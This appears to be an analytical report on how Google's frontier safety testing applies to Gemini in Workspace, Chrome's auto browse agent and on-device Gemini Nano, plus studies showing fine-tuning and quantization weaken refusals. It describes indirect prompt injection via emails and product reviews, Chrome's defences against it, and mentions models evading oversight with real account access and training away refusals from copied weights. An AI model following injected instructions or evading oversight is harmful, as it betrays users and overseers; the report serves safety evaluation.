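The researchers tested the model without the protections Google adds in its products and assumed that the malicious text always reached the model, so the rates in the table don't measure how often attacks succeed in Gmail.

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes those protections for Workspace and the Gemini app. Separate models look for malicious instructions in emails and files and filter them out. Google also adds instructions to keep Gemini on the user's task. Other software removes suspicious links and blocks external images, which attackers can use to steal data. Gemini asks the user to confirm some risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event, and notifies them when it has blocked an attack.

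An attentive user would have a good chance of stopping the experiment's email attack at the confirmation step, because the preview card would show an unfamiliar address and the user's own passport number. Confirmation wouldn't help if the injected text made Gemini leave an important message out of a summary, because there would be no action to confirm and the user asked for the summary to avoid reading the whole thread.

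Google does test the complete products. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) explains that the company simulates attacks on Gmail, Docs and other programs with and without a given defense to measure its effect. This is the right kind of test for a product variant because it includes the model, the tools and the filters. But Gavish gives no success rates, so outsiders can't tell how much of the risk in the 2025 study remains. He also describes injection as a problem with no permanent solution. Any published rate would soon be out of date, because Google changes some of its defenses through quick configuration updates.

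### What the published results cover

If Workspace runs released models unchanged, those models' capability results are a good guide to what Gemini can do there. For the Gmail features of January 2026, "Gemini 3" could mean Pro or Flash, but the difference hardly matters because Google did not report that either had reached a critical capability level (CCL). Google extended several of those features to companies in February (Barnes, 2026, *More personalized and proactive assistance in Gmail coming to business customers*), and the same reasoning would apply to them if the model stayed the same.

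That reasoning doesn't apply to the actions Google added in September. Google hasn't named the model behind them, and the more capable Gemini models of that autumn came much closer to reaching the CCLs for biology and cyber attacks. If Google moved Workspace to one of those models, customers would need to know which one to look up its test results.

Private data could also matter for harmful manipulation. Gemini can draft a message to a colleague after reading years of correspondence with them, and Gmail's suggested replies imitate the user's style. Someone who took over an account could use both features to deceive people who trust its owner. Google's manipulation study of Gemini 3 Pro provides little evidence about this situation. However, the harm from a single stolen account would be much smaller than the large-scale harm described in the CCL.

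If Google does train a separate model for Workspace, outsiders don't know which model it started from or what behavior it rewarded. For Search, Google at least reported that it had trained the AI Mode model to find and check facts. Training a Workspace model to carry out requests in comments and emails could make it more likely than the released version to follow injected commands, while training it on simulated attacks, as Google did with Gemini 2.5, could make it less likely to follow them.

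## Gemini in Chrome as assistant and browser agent

Gemini acts through Google's own programs in Workspace, but in Chrome it can also act on other companies' websites, using the user's accounts there. The models that do this run on Google's servers, unlike Gemini Nano, the small model that Chrome can run on the user's device.

Chrome has two such features. The first is an assistant in a side panel that answers questions about open pages. It can draw on up to 10 tabs at once, according to *Google steers Chrome users to Gemini for product details and reviews* (Rijo, 2026), so a shopper can ask it to compare a kettle's customer reviews from several stores. One example in Google's *Go behind the browser with Chrome’s new AI features* is combining travel plans from several tabs into one itinerary. For safety testing, the assistant is mostly a case of retrieval.

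The second feature is auto browse, which scrolls, clicks and types for the user. Google launched it in January 2026 for paying subscribers in the United States. It reached Android phones there in August, according to *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades* (Sood, 2026).

### Filling a shopping basket

A user might ask auto browse to find three plain white T-shirts and put them in a basket. Google explains most of what happens next in its help page, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, and in a post by Chrome's security team, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025).

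Gemini first shows the user a plan and does nothing until the user clicks "Start Task". Chrome then opens a tab for the task. A planning model receives the request and the content of the shop's page, and proposes an action, such as typing "white T-shirt" into the search box. Chrome is designed to leave out embedded content from unrelated sites, such as an advertisement.

A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the proposed action serves the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but not the page, so text on the page can't influence it directly. If it rejects the action, the planning model has to try something else or return control to the user. If it approves, Chrome carries out the action. According to 9to5Google's *Chrome rolling out Gemini 3-powered ‘auto browse’ with Google AI Pro* (2026), this happens on the user's computer, although the model runs in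 the cloud. The cycle then repeats with the next page.

The user can watch each step in a log and stop the task at any time. Some steps also need the user's involvement.

| Step | What Google says the user should have to do |
|---|---|
| Starting the task | Approve the plan |
| Searching a shop and filling the basket | Nothing |
| Signing in with a saved password | Give permission; the model doesn't receive the password |
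| Submitting a form or sending a message | Confirm |
| Opening a site with highly sensitive financial or health data | Confirm |
| Creating an account, accepting terms or paying | Take over and do it personally |

The last three rows describe goals that Google does not guarantee. Google says the agent could make mistakes, including buying something without permission. It calls the feature experimental and holds the user responsible for the result.

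### Which model runs in Chrome

| Feature | Announced | Model Google named |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant and auto browse on computers | January 2026 | Gemini 3 |
| Image editing in the side panel | January 2026 | Nano Banana |
| Assistant and auto browse on Android | Spring 2026 | Gemini 3.1 |

Google's January launch post, *The new era of browsing*, called Gemini 3 "our most intelligent model", and *Bringing the best of Gemini in Chrome to Android* used the same words for Gemini 3.1. The phrase suggests the Pro model in each case, but both families also included lighter models, and a router could send simple questions to one of those. A July 2026 copy of Google's auto browse help page does not name a model.

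That month, Coimbra and Dsilva (2026) announced in *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome* that, with the user's permission, Gemini Spark, another Google assistant for longer tasks, can now use auto browse and the user's logged-in accounts. Spark uses Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to Google's *Gemini 3.5*, but it's unclear whether that model chooses the clicks or passes the task to whichever model auto browse normally uses.

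Neither launch post mentions a version of Gemini trained specially for Chrome, and Parker's account is slight evidence that there wasn't one in December 2025. Parker says the Chrome team had "upstreamed" known attacks to train Gemini to resist them. In software development, that word usually means sending a change back to the shared original, so the training probably went into the general model. The critic is a separate model "built with Gemini", which could mean anything from Gemini with its own instructions to a fine-tuned model.

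### The Computer Use model card

Google trained a special model to operate browsers three months before it launched auto browse. Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025) announced that the model was available to developers. The model receives a request, a screenshot and a list of recent actions, and returns the next action, such as a click at a given point on the screen. The developer's software carries out the action and sends back a new screenshot.

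Versions of this model also ran Project Mariner, Google's earlier browser agent, and some AI Mode features. Chrome wasn't listed among the products that used it, so the model may have no direct connection to auto browse. The model's documentation is still the best public example of how Google applied the Frontier Safety Framework to a browser agent.

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025), the model is the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with further training in controlling user interfaces. Google relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro's ethics and safety evaluations, but it didn't rely on that model's dangerous-capability results or report new ones. It declared the Computer Use model "not in scope for a Frontier Safety Framework assessment" because people could use it only through the Computer Use tool, which limited it to controlling browsers and mobile interfaces.

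The conclusion may be right, but the reason is weak. A critical capability level (CCL) describes what a model can do without safeguards, so a restriction on its use belongs in the later judgment about remaining risk. A browser isn't much of a restriction either, since people can use one to write programs, rent servers and send email.

Google could have made a better argument. It had found Gemini 2.5 Pro below every CCL, and training a model to click buttons is unlikely to teach it much about pathogens or software exploits. This argument would have been weakest on cyber attacks, where 2.5 Pro had already met the alert threshold, but a short run of the automated cyber tests could have addressed that.

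The parent model's ordinary safety results also don't cover clicking the wrong button or filling in the wrong form, which a chat model can't do and the card lists as risks of the new model. Google trained the new model to recognize high-stakes actions, added a separate service that checks each action before it happens, and had specialists try to break the model. But the card reports only task-completion scores, with no error rate, attack success rate or other safety score.

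In June 2026 Google replaced its separate computer use model with a tool built into Gemini 3.5 Flash (Quiros, 2026, *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash*). The tool works on desktop computers as well as in browsers and on phones. This time the underlying model had a frontier safety statement. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), the company relied on the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro because it found no material increase in the relevant capabilities. It also ran additional cyber tests, because earlier Gemini 3 models had met the alert threshold, and found that 3.5 Flash was below the CCL.

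That card dates from 19 May, five weeks before the tool's release. Google DeepMind's index still showed that date in late November, so Google didn't update the card when it added the tool. But Google had measured how well the model completes tasks on a computer before the release. On the OSWorld-Verified test, 3.5 Flash scored 78.4%, compared with 76.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 65.1% for Gemini 3 Flash.

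### New tools or new capabilities

The 2.5 Computer Use model was a later version of 2.5 Pro that Google had trained to be more capable. Under version 3.0 of the framework, which applied in October 2025, meaningful new capabilities were enough to require a new assessment. On a plain reading, the model needed at least a brief assessment.

Auto browse is a harder case. If it runs an unchanged Gemini 3 model, Chrome has only added tools for clicking and typing. The OSWorld-Verified scores support treating this as the same model with new tools, since general Gemini models could already operate a computer when testers gave them access to one. However, a skill can't harm anyone if the model can use it only in a laboratory, and auto browse made this one available to ordinary subscribers.

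The two views differ over whether a capability result describes the most a model can do with good tools or what one product can do. Google aims to test models with suitable scaffolding, which fits the first view better. On that view, auto browse exposed a gap in the original assessment only if the testers hadn't given Gemini 3 a browser to control.

How much such a gap would matter depends on the risk domain. It would matter little for biological and chemical weapons, because anyone who can ask an agent to order something can also order it personally. In a cyber attack, using a mouse is slower than running commands directly, so a test with good programming tools should show more of what the model can do.

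Harmful manipulation is different because an agent can send messages as well as write them. The 610-person study of Gemini 3 Pro measured how persuasive the model was, but not how many people it could reach. Google's confirmation step and its limit of 200 tasks a day on the most expensive plan reduce that reach in Chrome.

### Access that a test may not include

Scaffolding makes a test more realistic, but the tested model still isn't the finished product. Even small differences in setup can change a score considerably. On WebVoyager, a benchmark of web tasks, the 2.5 Computer Use model scored 88.9% on the official leaderboard and 79.9% when the company Browserbase measured it. That 9-point gap is slightly larger than the model's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Browserbase's test.

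Gemini in Chrome also has access to accounts and personal data that would be hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Auto browse can work on sites where the user is already logged in, and it can use information from the user's Gmail and other Google apps. Google also planned to let Chrome remember past conversations. A test account with a few invented emails gives a model much less information to use.

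This access matters most for misalignment. A model that is good at evading oversight could do more damage with a real person's bank, mail and work accounts than in an artificial test. A low score on stealth tests would still be reassuring, because it would mean the model lacked the ability to evade oversight, whatever accounts it could use. The access matters more once Google can no longer rule out that a model is approaching that ability, as happened with Argon.

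Long use also reveals rare behavior. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent does something seriously unwanted in one of every 10,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 independent tasks would have about a 10% chance of showing it even once, while a product handling a million tasks a day would produce about 100 cases daily. A test before release would probably miss such behavior, but Google's monitoring after release could catch it.

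The product doesn't have every advantage, though. Auto browse has to work within safeguards that capability tests deliberately leave out.

### Chrome's safeguards for the agent

Most of Chrome's safeguards address indirect prompt injection. For a browser agent, the hidden instructions could be in a customer review of the T-shirt.

Parker also describes limits on the websites the agent can use during a task. The design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. A separate check decides whether a new site is relevant, without reading web content that could mislead it. This would make it harder for an attack hidden on the T-shirt page to send the agent to the user's bank. The first release tracked only the second list.

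A classifier also checks every page for injected instructions while the agent works. Chrome blocks the agent from opening web addresses that the model made up, because an address can contain private information. The critic, at least, is part of the released product, since Google Cloud describes it as working with auto browse.

Google tests these defenses together by generating malicious websites and recording how often they mislead the agent, so engineers can see immediately whether a change has made it safer. Neither Parker's account of these tests nor Gavish's account of the Workspace tests includes an attack success rate. Google also offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating serious breaches, which is useful but doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* similarly criticized Google for publishing no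 research or attack results when it announced that the computer use tool had been trained against injection.

Even a published rate for Chrome would apply only to Chrome, because much of the protection is in the browser. An attack that fails there might work easily in a developer's agent that uses the same model. Developers who use the model through Google's *Computer use* tool have to provide their own secure environment and carry out the actions themselves. Google's software can mark an action as allowed, blocked or in need of confirmation, but scanning screenshots for injected instructions is optional.

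A rate would also soon be out of date, as in Workspace. In April 2026, Google's help page listed no step between submitting a request and Gemini carrying it out. By July, the user had to approve a plan first.

Outsiders can find it hard to separate evidence about models from evidence about products. The *Gemini* entry in the AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted public catalogue of AI agents, covers the Gemini app. It takes the app's dangerous capability results from Gemini 2.5 Pro and its technical safeguards from the Computer Use card. Both sources are relevant, but neither is a test of the app.

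Chrome's agent safeguards would also contribute little to a safety case for a misuse CCL. They protect a well-meaning user from hostile websites and from the agent's mistakes. The critic checks whether an action serves the user's goal, so it would allow a harmful action that serves an attacker's goal. An attacker would also approve every confirmation request. The relevant safeguard against misuse is the agent's ability to recognize and refuse prohibited tasks. Google mentions this ability on its help page but gives no figures there for how well it works.

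## Gemini Nano on Android phones and in Chrome

Unlike the models behind Chrome's assistant and browser agent, Gemini Nano can work without an internet connection, and the text it reads can stay on the user's phone or computer. But it has to fit in the memory of a phone that is also running other apps, so it is much weaker than the Gemini models Google tests for dangerous capabilities. This is the main reason to think Nano doesn't need such a test. Google has less control over Nano after release than over any model on its servers.

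### From the first Nano models to Nano 4

Google's 2023 technical report on Gemini 1.0 describes two Nano models, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion weights. Google distilled both from larger Gemini models and then quantized them to 4 bits per weight. So Nano was a separate model from the start, and testing a larger Gemini model could at most give an upper limit on Nano's capabilities.

Google now identifies Nano models by generation. The table is based on a July 2026 copy of Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*, a page for app developers, and on later reports about Nano 4.

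| Generation | Stated relation to Google's open Gemma models | Some of the phones |
|---|---|---|
| nano-v2 | None on that page | Pixel 9, Galaxy Z Fold7 |
| nano-v3 | Same architecture as Gemma 3n | Pixel 10, Galaxy S26 |
| nano-v4 | Based on Gemma 4 | Galaxy Z Fold8 and Flip8, Pixel 11 |

Gemma is a family of models whose weights anyone can download. Google wrote that nano-v3 has the same architecture as Gemma 3n, meaning the same arrangement of layers and connections. Models with the same architecture can have different weights, so this is a weaker link than the one Google announced between Nano 4 and Gemma 4 in April 2026. According to 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year*, Nano 4 has two versions. Nano 4 Fast is based on Gemma 4 E2B, and Nano 4 Full is based on the larger Gemma 4 E4B, which is about three times slower but better at reasoning.

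Nano 4 reached customers in July, on Samsung's new folding phones (9to5Google's *Gemini Intelligence and Gemini Nano 4 launch with Galaxy Z Fold 8*). Its status on Google's own phones is less clear. On 12 August, Eason, Hairston and Agyemang (2026) wrote in *Enhance your app for the new Pixel lineup* that Pixel 11 phones "are built to run Gemini Nano 4". Two weeks later, Google's documentation listed four Pixel 11 models and three Samsung models as nano-v4 devices (Li, *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones*). But on 6 November, 石井 (2026) reported in *Pixel 11「Gemini Nano 4（プレビュー）」ついに展開* that the Pixel 11 had only just received a setting for trying Nano 4, which was in the developer menu and labelled "preview". The setting may give early access to newer builds of a model the phone already uses, or ordinary Pixel 11 features may still have been running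 on an older Nano in November.

### How far Nano 4 is from Gemma 4

The "E" in E2B and E4B stands for "effective". E2B has 5.1 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), but 2.8 billion of them are in tables used only for lookups, so it needs about as much computation as a model with 2.3 billion. E4B has 8 billion, of which 4.5 billion are effective.

Android Authority's *I tested Google’s upcoming Gemini Nano 4* (2026) gives file sizes of 4.2 gigabytes for E2B and 5.9 gigabytes for E4B. At 16 bits per parameter, the files would be about 10 and 16 gigabytes, so they must already be quantized to an average of six or seven bits per parameter.

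"Based on" is as vague as "custom" was for the Search models, since Nano 4 could be a compressed copy of Gemma 4 or the result of months of further training. Google says code that developers write for Gemma 4 will also work on phones with Nano 4, but that only shows the two models accept the same kinds of request. Shrivastava's *Google unveils Gemma 4 open models that can run on smartphones, PC* mentions additional performance optimizations in Nano 4, which could affect only its speed or its weights as well.

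Gemma 4 and Nano differ more clearly in how people get them. Google releases Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 license, so anyone can download the weights, retrain them and build them into a product. Apps that use Nano send requests to a copy that Google manages and receive answers.

A phone can have both Gemini Nano and Gemma. In July, Google introduced a version of Gemma 4 E2B for the chip in its Pixel phones, according to *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* (Bonggolto, 2026). It lets apps on the Pixel 10 plan trips and control smart home devices offline. Those apps run Gemma, so Google's safety statements about Gemma apply more directly to them than to Nano.

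### One model for many apps

On Android, a system service called AICore keeps one copy of Nano and runs it for every app that needs it. Jetstream lists features that use the service, including summaries in the Recorder app, suggested replies on Google's keyboard, and scam detection in the Phone and Messages apps.

Suppose a news app requests a summary of an article. AICore checks the article against its safety filters, then runs the shared Nano model with an adapter for summaries. It checks the summary against the filters before returning it to the app. Each specialized feature, such as summarization, has its own small adapter, according to InfoQ (2025).

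The adapters use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Much of a language model consists of large tables of weights, or matrices. To adapt a matrix W, engineers leave it fixed and train two much smaller matrices, B and A, whose product has the same dimensions as W. The phone then computes with W + BA. In an invented example, a W with 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns contains 4 million weights. If B has 2,000 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 2,000 columns, they contain 64,000 weights in total, or 1.6% as many. A phone can therefore store one Nano model and several adapters more easily than several complete models.

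A single phone runs several slightly different variants of Nano. An adapter for summaries or proofreading is very unlikely to teach a model anything about pathogens, but it could weaken the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Zhang and Couque (2024) write in *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano* that when Google trains an adapter, it includes safety examples suited to the app to preserve the model's safety features.

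Google couldn't guarantee that for adapters made by others. A 2024 copy of Google's page on AICore invited app developers to supply their own. A later version of the page, *Gemini Nano*, doesn't include the invitation. It describes ready-made features and a Prompt API, which lets apps send Nano their own requests. The Prompt API matters more for misuse than the ready-made features because an attacker can use it to ask Nano almost anything.

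### The file in Chrome's folder

Chrome on computers has its own copy of Nano, which it uses to help people write and to detect scams. In May 2026 the computer scientist Alexander Hanff reported that Chrome was downloading the model without asking. A reporter for Engadget checked the claim in *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* and found a file of just over 4 gigabytes, named weights.bin, on one Mac. When the reporter deleted its folder, the file came back within minutes. A second Mac and a colleague's laptop didn't have the file.

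Chrome doesn't install the file on every computer. Sims found in *Google Chrome has been silently pushing a 4GB AI model* that two Windows computers a few years old were ineligible. Hanff's middle estimate of the scale of the rollout, 500 million devices, is a guess.

In August, Google updated its help page to say that Chrome needs about 20 gigabytes of free space for its on-device models. The models still take up only about 4 gigabytes, according to *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* (Kerns, 2026). Some headlines confused the two figures, including InternetUA's *Chrome став самовільно скачувати на диск ШІ-модель розміром 20 ГБ* (2026), which announced a 20-gigabyte model. The article itself explains the figures correctly and describes a switch in Chrome's system settings that deletes the models and stops Chrome from downloading them again.

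Hanff's complaint is about consent. He accuses Google of breaking European privacy law, and he could be right even if the model is harmless. The case matters for frontier safety because the weights are in a folder that a user can find, open and presumably copy. None of these reports identifies the generation of Nano in the file. Its size is close to that of Gemma 4 E2B, but people had been noticing the downloads for about a year by May, when Gemma 4 was only a month old. We therefore may not be able to infer anything about the model in Chrome from the relation between Nano 4 and Gemma 4.

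### Google's safety statements about Nano and Gemma

| Source | Model it covers | What Google reports |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Couque | Gemini Nano | Safety training, safety examples for adapters, and filters on prompts and answers; no test results |
| Gemma 3n model card | Gemma 3n | Few policy violations in tests of child safety, content safety and representational harms |
| Gemma 4 model card | Gemma 4 | Few policy violations, and major improvements over earlier Gemma models |

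None of these safety statements mentions the Frontier Safety Framework or a critical capability level (CCL), and neither does Google's page on Nano for Android developers. The index of model cards has no card for Nano. It lists one for Gemini 1.0, the family that included the first Nano models, but that family is older than the framework. Google may have assessed later Nano models without publishing the results.

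Google DeepMind makes the broadest claim in the Gemma 4 card, writing that the model "undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations as our proprietary Gemini models". Those evaluations could include the frontier tests, but the text that follows describes only content safety tests, which don't measure how much the model could help with a harmful request if it didn't refuse. It's also unclear what "the same" would mean for the frontier tests, since Google tests some Gemini models in full and relies on another model's results for others.

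Google DeepMind similarly promises on its product page, *Gemma 4*, "the same rigorous infrastructure security protocols" as for proprietary models. These protocols concern tampering and theft while Google develops the model, and have little to do with what people can do with the weights after downloading them.

Google's older card, the *Gemma 3n model card*, gives more detail about who did the testing. According to the card, staff outside the development team ran some of the evaluations and kept their prompts secret so that the developers couldn't train the model on the answers. These staff reported notable results to an internal safety council before the release. The card also states that the prompts were mainly in English, which is a limitation for a model trained on more than 140 languages.

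To apply the Gemma results to Nano, Google would have to show that Nano's weights behave like Gemma's. Google tested both Gemma models without filters, and AICore adds them, so an unmodified copy of Gemma would probably give fewer harmful answers inside AICore than it did in the tests. But Nano also has adapters and may have had other training. Google also measured Gemma 3n's benchmark scores at 32 bits per weight, a much higher precision than phones normally use.

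### Is Nano too weak to need a test?

Google's lower-capability argument for Gemini 3 Flash would apply to Nano by a far larger margin. There are no published frontier safety results for Nano, but general benchmarks of the related Gemma models give some idea of how much less capable it is.

| Test | Gemma 3n E2B | Gemma 3n E4B | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (academic subjects) | 40.5% | 50.6% | 60.0% | 69.4% | 85.2% |
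| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 24.8% | 23.7% | 43.4% | 58.6% | 84.3% |
| Tau2 (tasks with tools, average) | | | 24.5% | 42.2% | 76.9% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 5 | 6 | 15 | 19 | 39 |

The index scores come from Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, and the other scores come from Google's model cards. GPQA Diamond offers four possible answers to each question, so guessing gives about 25%, and the two Gemma 3n models did no better. A model at this level could still repeat a dangerous fact, but it would be little help to a novice trying to understand why an experiment had failed.

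The tool scores matter for cyber attacks because an attacker has to take many steps and recover from mistakes. Gemma 4 E2B failed three out of four of the tool tasks, which are much easier than a cyber attack. Gemini 3 Pro, a far stronger model, completed none of the 13 simulated attacks in Google's newer cyber test. A phone model based on E2B is very unlikely to do better.

Gemini 3 Pro is a better upper limit for this comparison than the newest flagship, Argon, which may be close to two CCLs. Gemini 3 Pro's 2025 result remains useful, however strong later Gemini models become, as long as Nano is weaker than that model and the CCLs stay the same. But Google added the lower CBRN threshold, the tracked capability level (TCL), only in April 2026, so the Gemini 3 Pro report doesn't show whether that model was below it. Nano 4 very probably is below the TCL, but a recent result for a model below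 it would be better evidence.

The argument is also less certain for harmful manipulation. Persuading someone may require less knowledge and planning than attacking a network, and a small model can already write fluent messages. The CCL requires systematic, large effects on people's beliefs and behavior, which a phone model seems unlikely to produce. But science questions are a poor measure of this ability. Google could measure it better by running its existing manipulation tests on Nano.

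### How long the argument will hold

Small models are improving quickly. Between Gemma 3n, whose card dates from June 2025, and Gemma 4 in April 2026, the smaller phone model's index score tripled and the larger one's slightly more than tripled. Gemma 4 E4B also beat Gemma 3 27B, a much larger model from the previous generation, on every benchmark where the Gemma 4 card gives scores for both. Part of the gain probably comes from a "thinking" mode that lets the new models reason before they answer. The older models lacked this mode or had it turned off. People who use the new models get the mode too, so the gain is real for them.

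A phone model could stay far behind the frontier and still reach a CCL, because frontier status depends on how a model compares with Google's other models, while reaching a CCL depends on what it can do in the world. Suppose, with invented dates, that Google's best model reaches the biological CCL in 2027 and phone models are always three years behind. A phone model would reach the same level in 2030, but Google wouldn't have to assess it under the rule for new frontier models because it would still be well behind the frontier.

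The framework's optional lighter check for models behind the frontier could catch such a phone model, but Google hasn't committed to running it. Committing to it for Nano would take little work, because new generations have arrived about once a year and Google already has automated versions of some of its dangerous-capability tests. Google could run those tests on each generation, using the same weights that phones will use.

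Tool calling and thinking mode are another reason to check. When Google previewed Nano 4, it planned to add support for tool calling, and in the August announcement it also gave developers access to thinking mode. A test of the model without tools or thinking would therefore underestimate what an app can do with it.

### What Google can't do from a distance

Google's safeguards for a strong model on its servers don't work the same way for a model on someone's phone, and some don't work at all. The table compares the framework's main types of safeguard against misuse.

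| Safeguard | Gemini on Google's servers | Nano on a device |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Users can't alter the weights | Someone who copies the weights may be able to train it away |
| Filters on prompts and answers | Google runs them | AICore runs them on the phone; other software could run copied weights without them |
| Monitoring | Google can look for patterns across many requests | AICore keeps no record of prompts or answers |
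| Action against accounts | Google can cut off a user who has an account | Suspending an account doesn't remove a copied model |
| Fixing a newly found jailbreak | One change protects everyone | Each device needs an update |

AICore deliberately doesn't store what people type or what Nano answers, and it has no direct access to the internet. This is good for someone whose phone summarizes a private conversation, but it also means that Google couldn't notice a person asking a long series of questions about toxins if each question were harmless alone.

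AICore, the software that runs Nano on the phone, restricts how much each app can use the model and lets an app use it only while the app is open on the screen. This makes it harder to produce thousands of scam messages on an unattended phone. But the limits wouldn't apply if someone copied the model's weights onto another machine and ran them without AICore.

Responsibility is also more divided, because Google's terms make app developers "solely responsible for the safety of their API client" and of the experience in their app. Developers can add moderation suited to their app's audience, but careless ones may add none. Either way, jailbreak tests of Argon in the Gemini app show very little about how Nano behaves in a developer's app.

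Google can send out a better version of Gemini Nano. AICore gets new models through the Play Store, and according to reports, Chrome can replace a missing model file without any action by the user. This works well for people who leave updates on, but a person who wants to misuse the model can stay offline or keep the old file.

### Weight security and open release

The framework recommends a security level for each CCL but doesn't require any of them for a model that hasn't reached a capability level. If Nano is below every CCL and TCL, the framework permits Google to put its weights on hundreds of millions of devices.

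If a later version of Nano reached the biological or cyber CCL, Google couldn't meet the recommended Security Level 2+ in the usual way. Background checks on staff and constant monitoring for intruders would do little to protect weights that were already on customers' devices. Google would have to decide either that open release was worth the risk or that its existing protection of the weights was adequate, for instance because it was at least as strong as the protection of models with similar capabilities.

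The framework doesn't mention models on users' devices, and it's unclear whether distributing Nano counts as open release. Google invites people to study and retrain Gemma's weights, but not Nano's. For an attacker who can extract and run Nano's weights, however, that difference is mostly one of legal permission.

Keeping Nano 4 secret has little practical importance at present, because anyone can download a similar model, Gemma 4 E2B or E4B. An attacker who wants more capability can download the 31B version, which is much stronger than either, so guarding Nano 4 more closely would hardly slow them down. Google can make this argument under the framework, which allows weaker security for a model that has no meaningful advantage over less protected public models.

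But the argument assumes that Gemma 4, especially the 31B version, was safe to release. If Google tested the 31B model for dangerous capabilities and found it below every level, that result would also cover Nano 4 by a wide margin, provided Google's changes added nothing important. The safety section of the Gemma 4 card includes no such result.

A safety test of Gemini Nano would have to be more demanding than one for a model on a server. After release, people can train the weights on new data, connect them to better tools, and share the results, and Google can't recall the copies. Testers would have to either test the model as Google ships it and allow a safety margin for these changes, or try some of the changes first, for example by training away the model's refusals and training it on specialist biology or security data.

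## What experiments show about results after a model is changed

Researchers have changed many models in the ways a product team might and run the same tests before and after each change. Most used small models with public weights, which they could retrain and compress themselves. They usually tested safeguards, often by measuring the share of harmful requests a model refuses. Fewer studies measured whether a change made a model better at something dangerous, which is the main question in Google's rule for later versions.

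### Fine-tuning on harmless data

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two chat models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. Before and after training, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions on subjects such as malware and fraud, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Training on Dolly did somewhat less damage. The models may have forgotten part of their safety training, or training on helpful answers may have worked against it.

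Two years later, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated the experiment with the newer Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model five times on each collection, changing only the random seed, which controls the chance elements of training. After each of five passes through the data, they tested the model on 440 harmful requests. Both models became substantially more harmful, whichever collection they were trained on.

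Two Llama models trained for four passes through the Dolly dataset, differing only in their random seed, fulfilled 73% and 82% of the harmful requests. So a product team that tests one training run and releases another can't assume that the two refuse equally often.

Fraser and colleagues also trained Llama on its own answers to the training questions. This did much less damage than training on human answers, which suggests that the unfamiliar content or style of the human answers caused most of the loss. A variant trained on text from a company's own models might therefore lose less than these experiments suggest, though the researchers tried this with only one small model.

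Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards without making the model worse at its job. In *SafeGene* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models from five families on four tasks. The models reached an average accuracy of 90.06% on the tasks, but the success rate of attacks on their safeguards rose from 32.21% to 39.91%. Adding a safety adapter reduced the attacks' success rate and left accuracy almost unchanged at 90.12%, so accuracy tests alone would not have revealed the difference in safety.

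The problem also affects models that take audio input. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that training on specially selected harmless recordings raised the success rate of jailbreaks from single digits to as much as 87.12%. That is a worst case, since a product team wouldn't normally select its data that way.

### Fine-tuning for dangerous capabilities

None of these experiments shows whether harmless training makes a model better at biology or cyber attacks. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI studied a more extreme case. Before the company released the weights of its gpt-oss model, they tried to train it to be as capable as possible in both fields. They used biological tasks with a web browser, and security challenges in a programming environment.

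The strengthened model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" capability level in both fields. It may have been slightly better at biology than other open models, but it didn't substantially advance what such models could do. OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss partly because of these results.

Testing a model after trying to strengthen it gives better evidence about later versions than testing the original weights alone. If people who are trying to strengthen a model can't push it past a dangerous level, a team training it to write shorter emails is very unlikely to do so by accident. One demanding test of a parent model could therefore cover many mild fine-tunes.

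The estimate could be too low, however, because better training methods or tools could later produce a stronger model. A result for gpt-oss also doesn't show how much the same training would increase Gemini's capabilities. Argon may already be approaching two critical capability levels (CCLs), so its worst case could well be above one of them. Google would then still have to test Argon's variants.

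### Quantization

A phone team that compresses a model and checks only the quality of its answers could miss a drop in how often the model refuses harmful requests. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of six small models and several compression formats. In nine of them, text quality rose or fell by no more than 2 percentage points, while refusals of harmful requests fell by between 12 and 68 points.

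Seven of those nine came from AWQ and GPTQ, two common 4-bit quantization methods, which accounted for only 11 of the 51 combinations. Q4_K_M, another format of about 4 bits, changed refusal rates by less than 3 points in all six models, but Kadadekar still rejected one of the six after the full set of safety checks.

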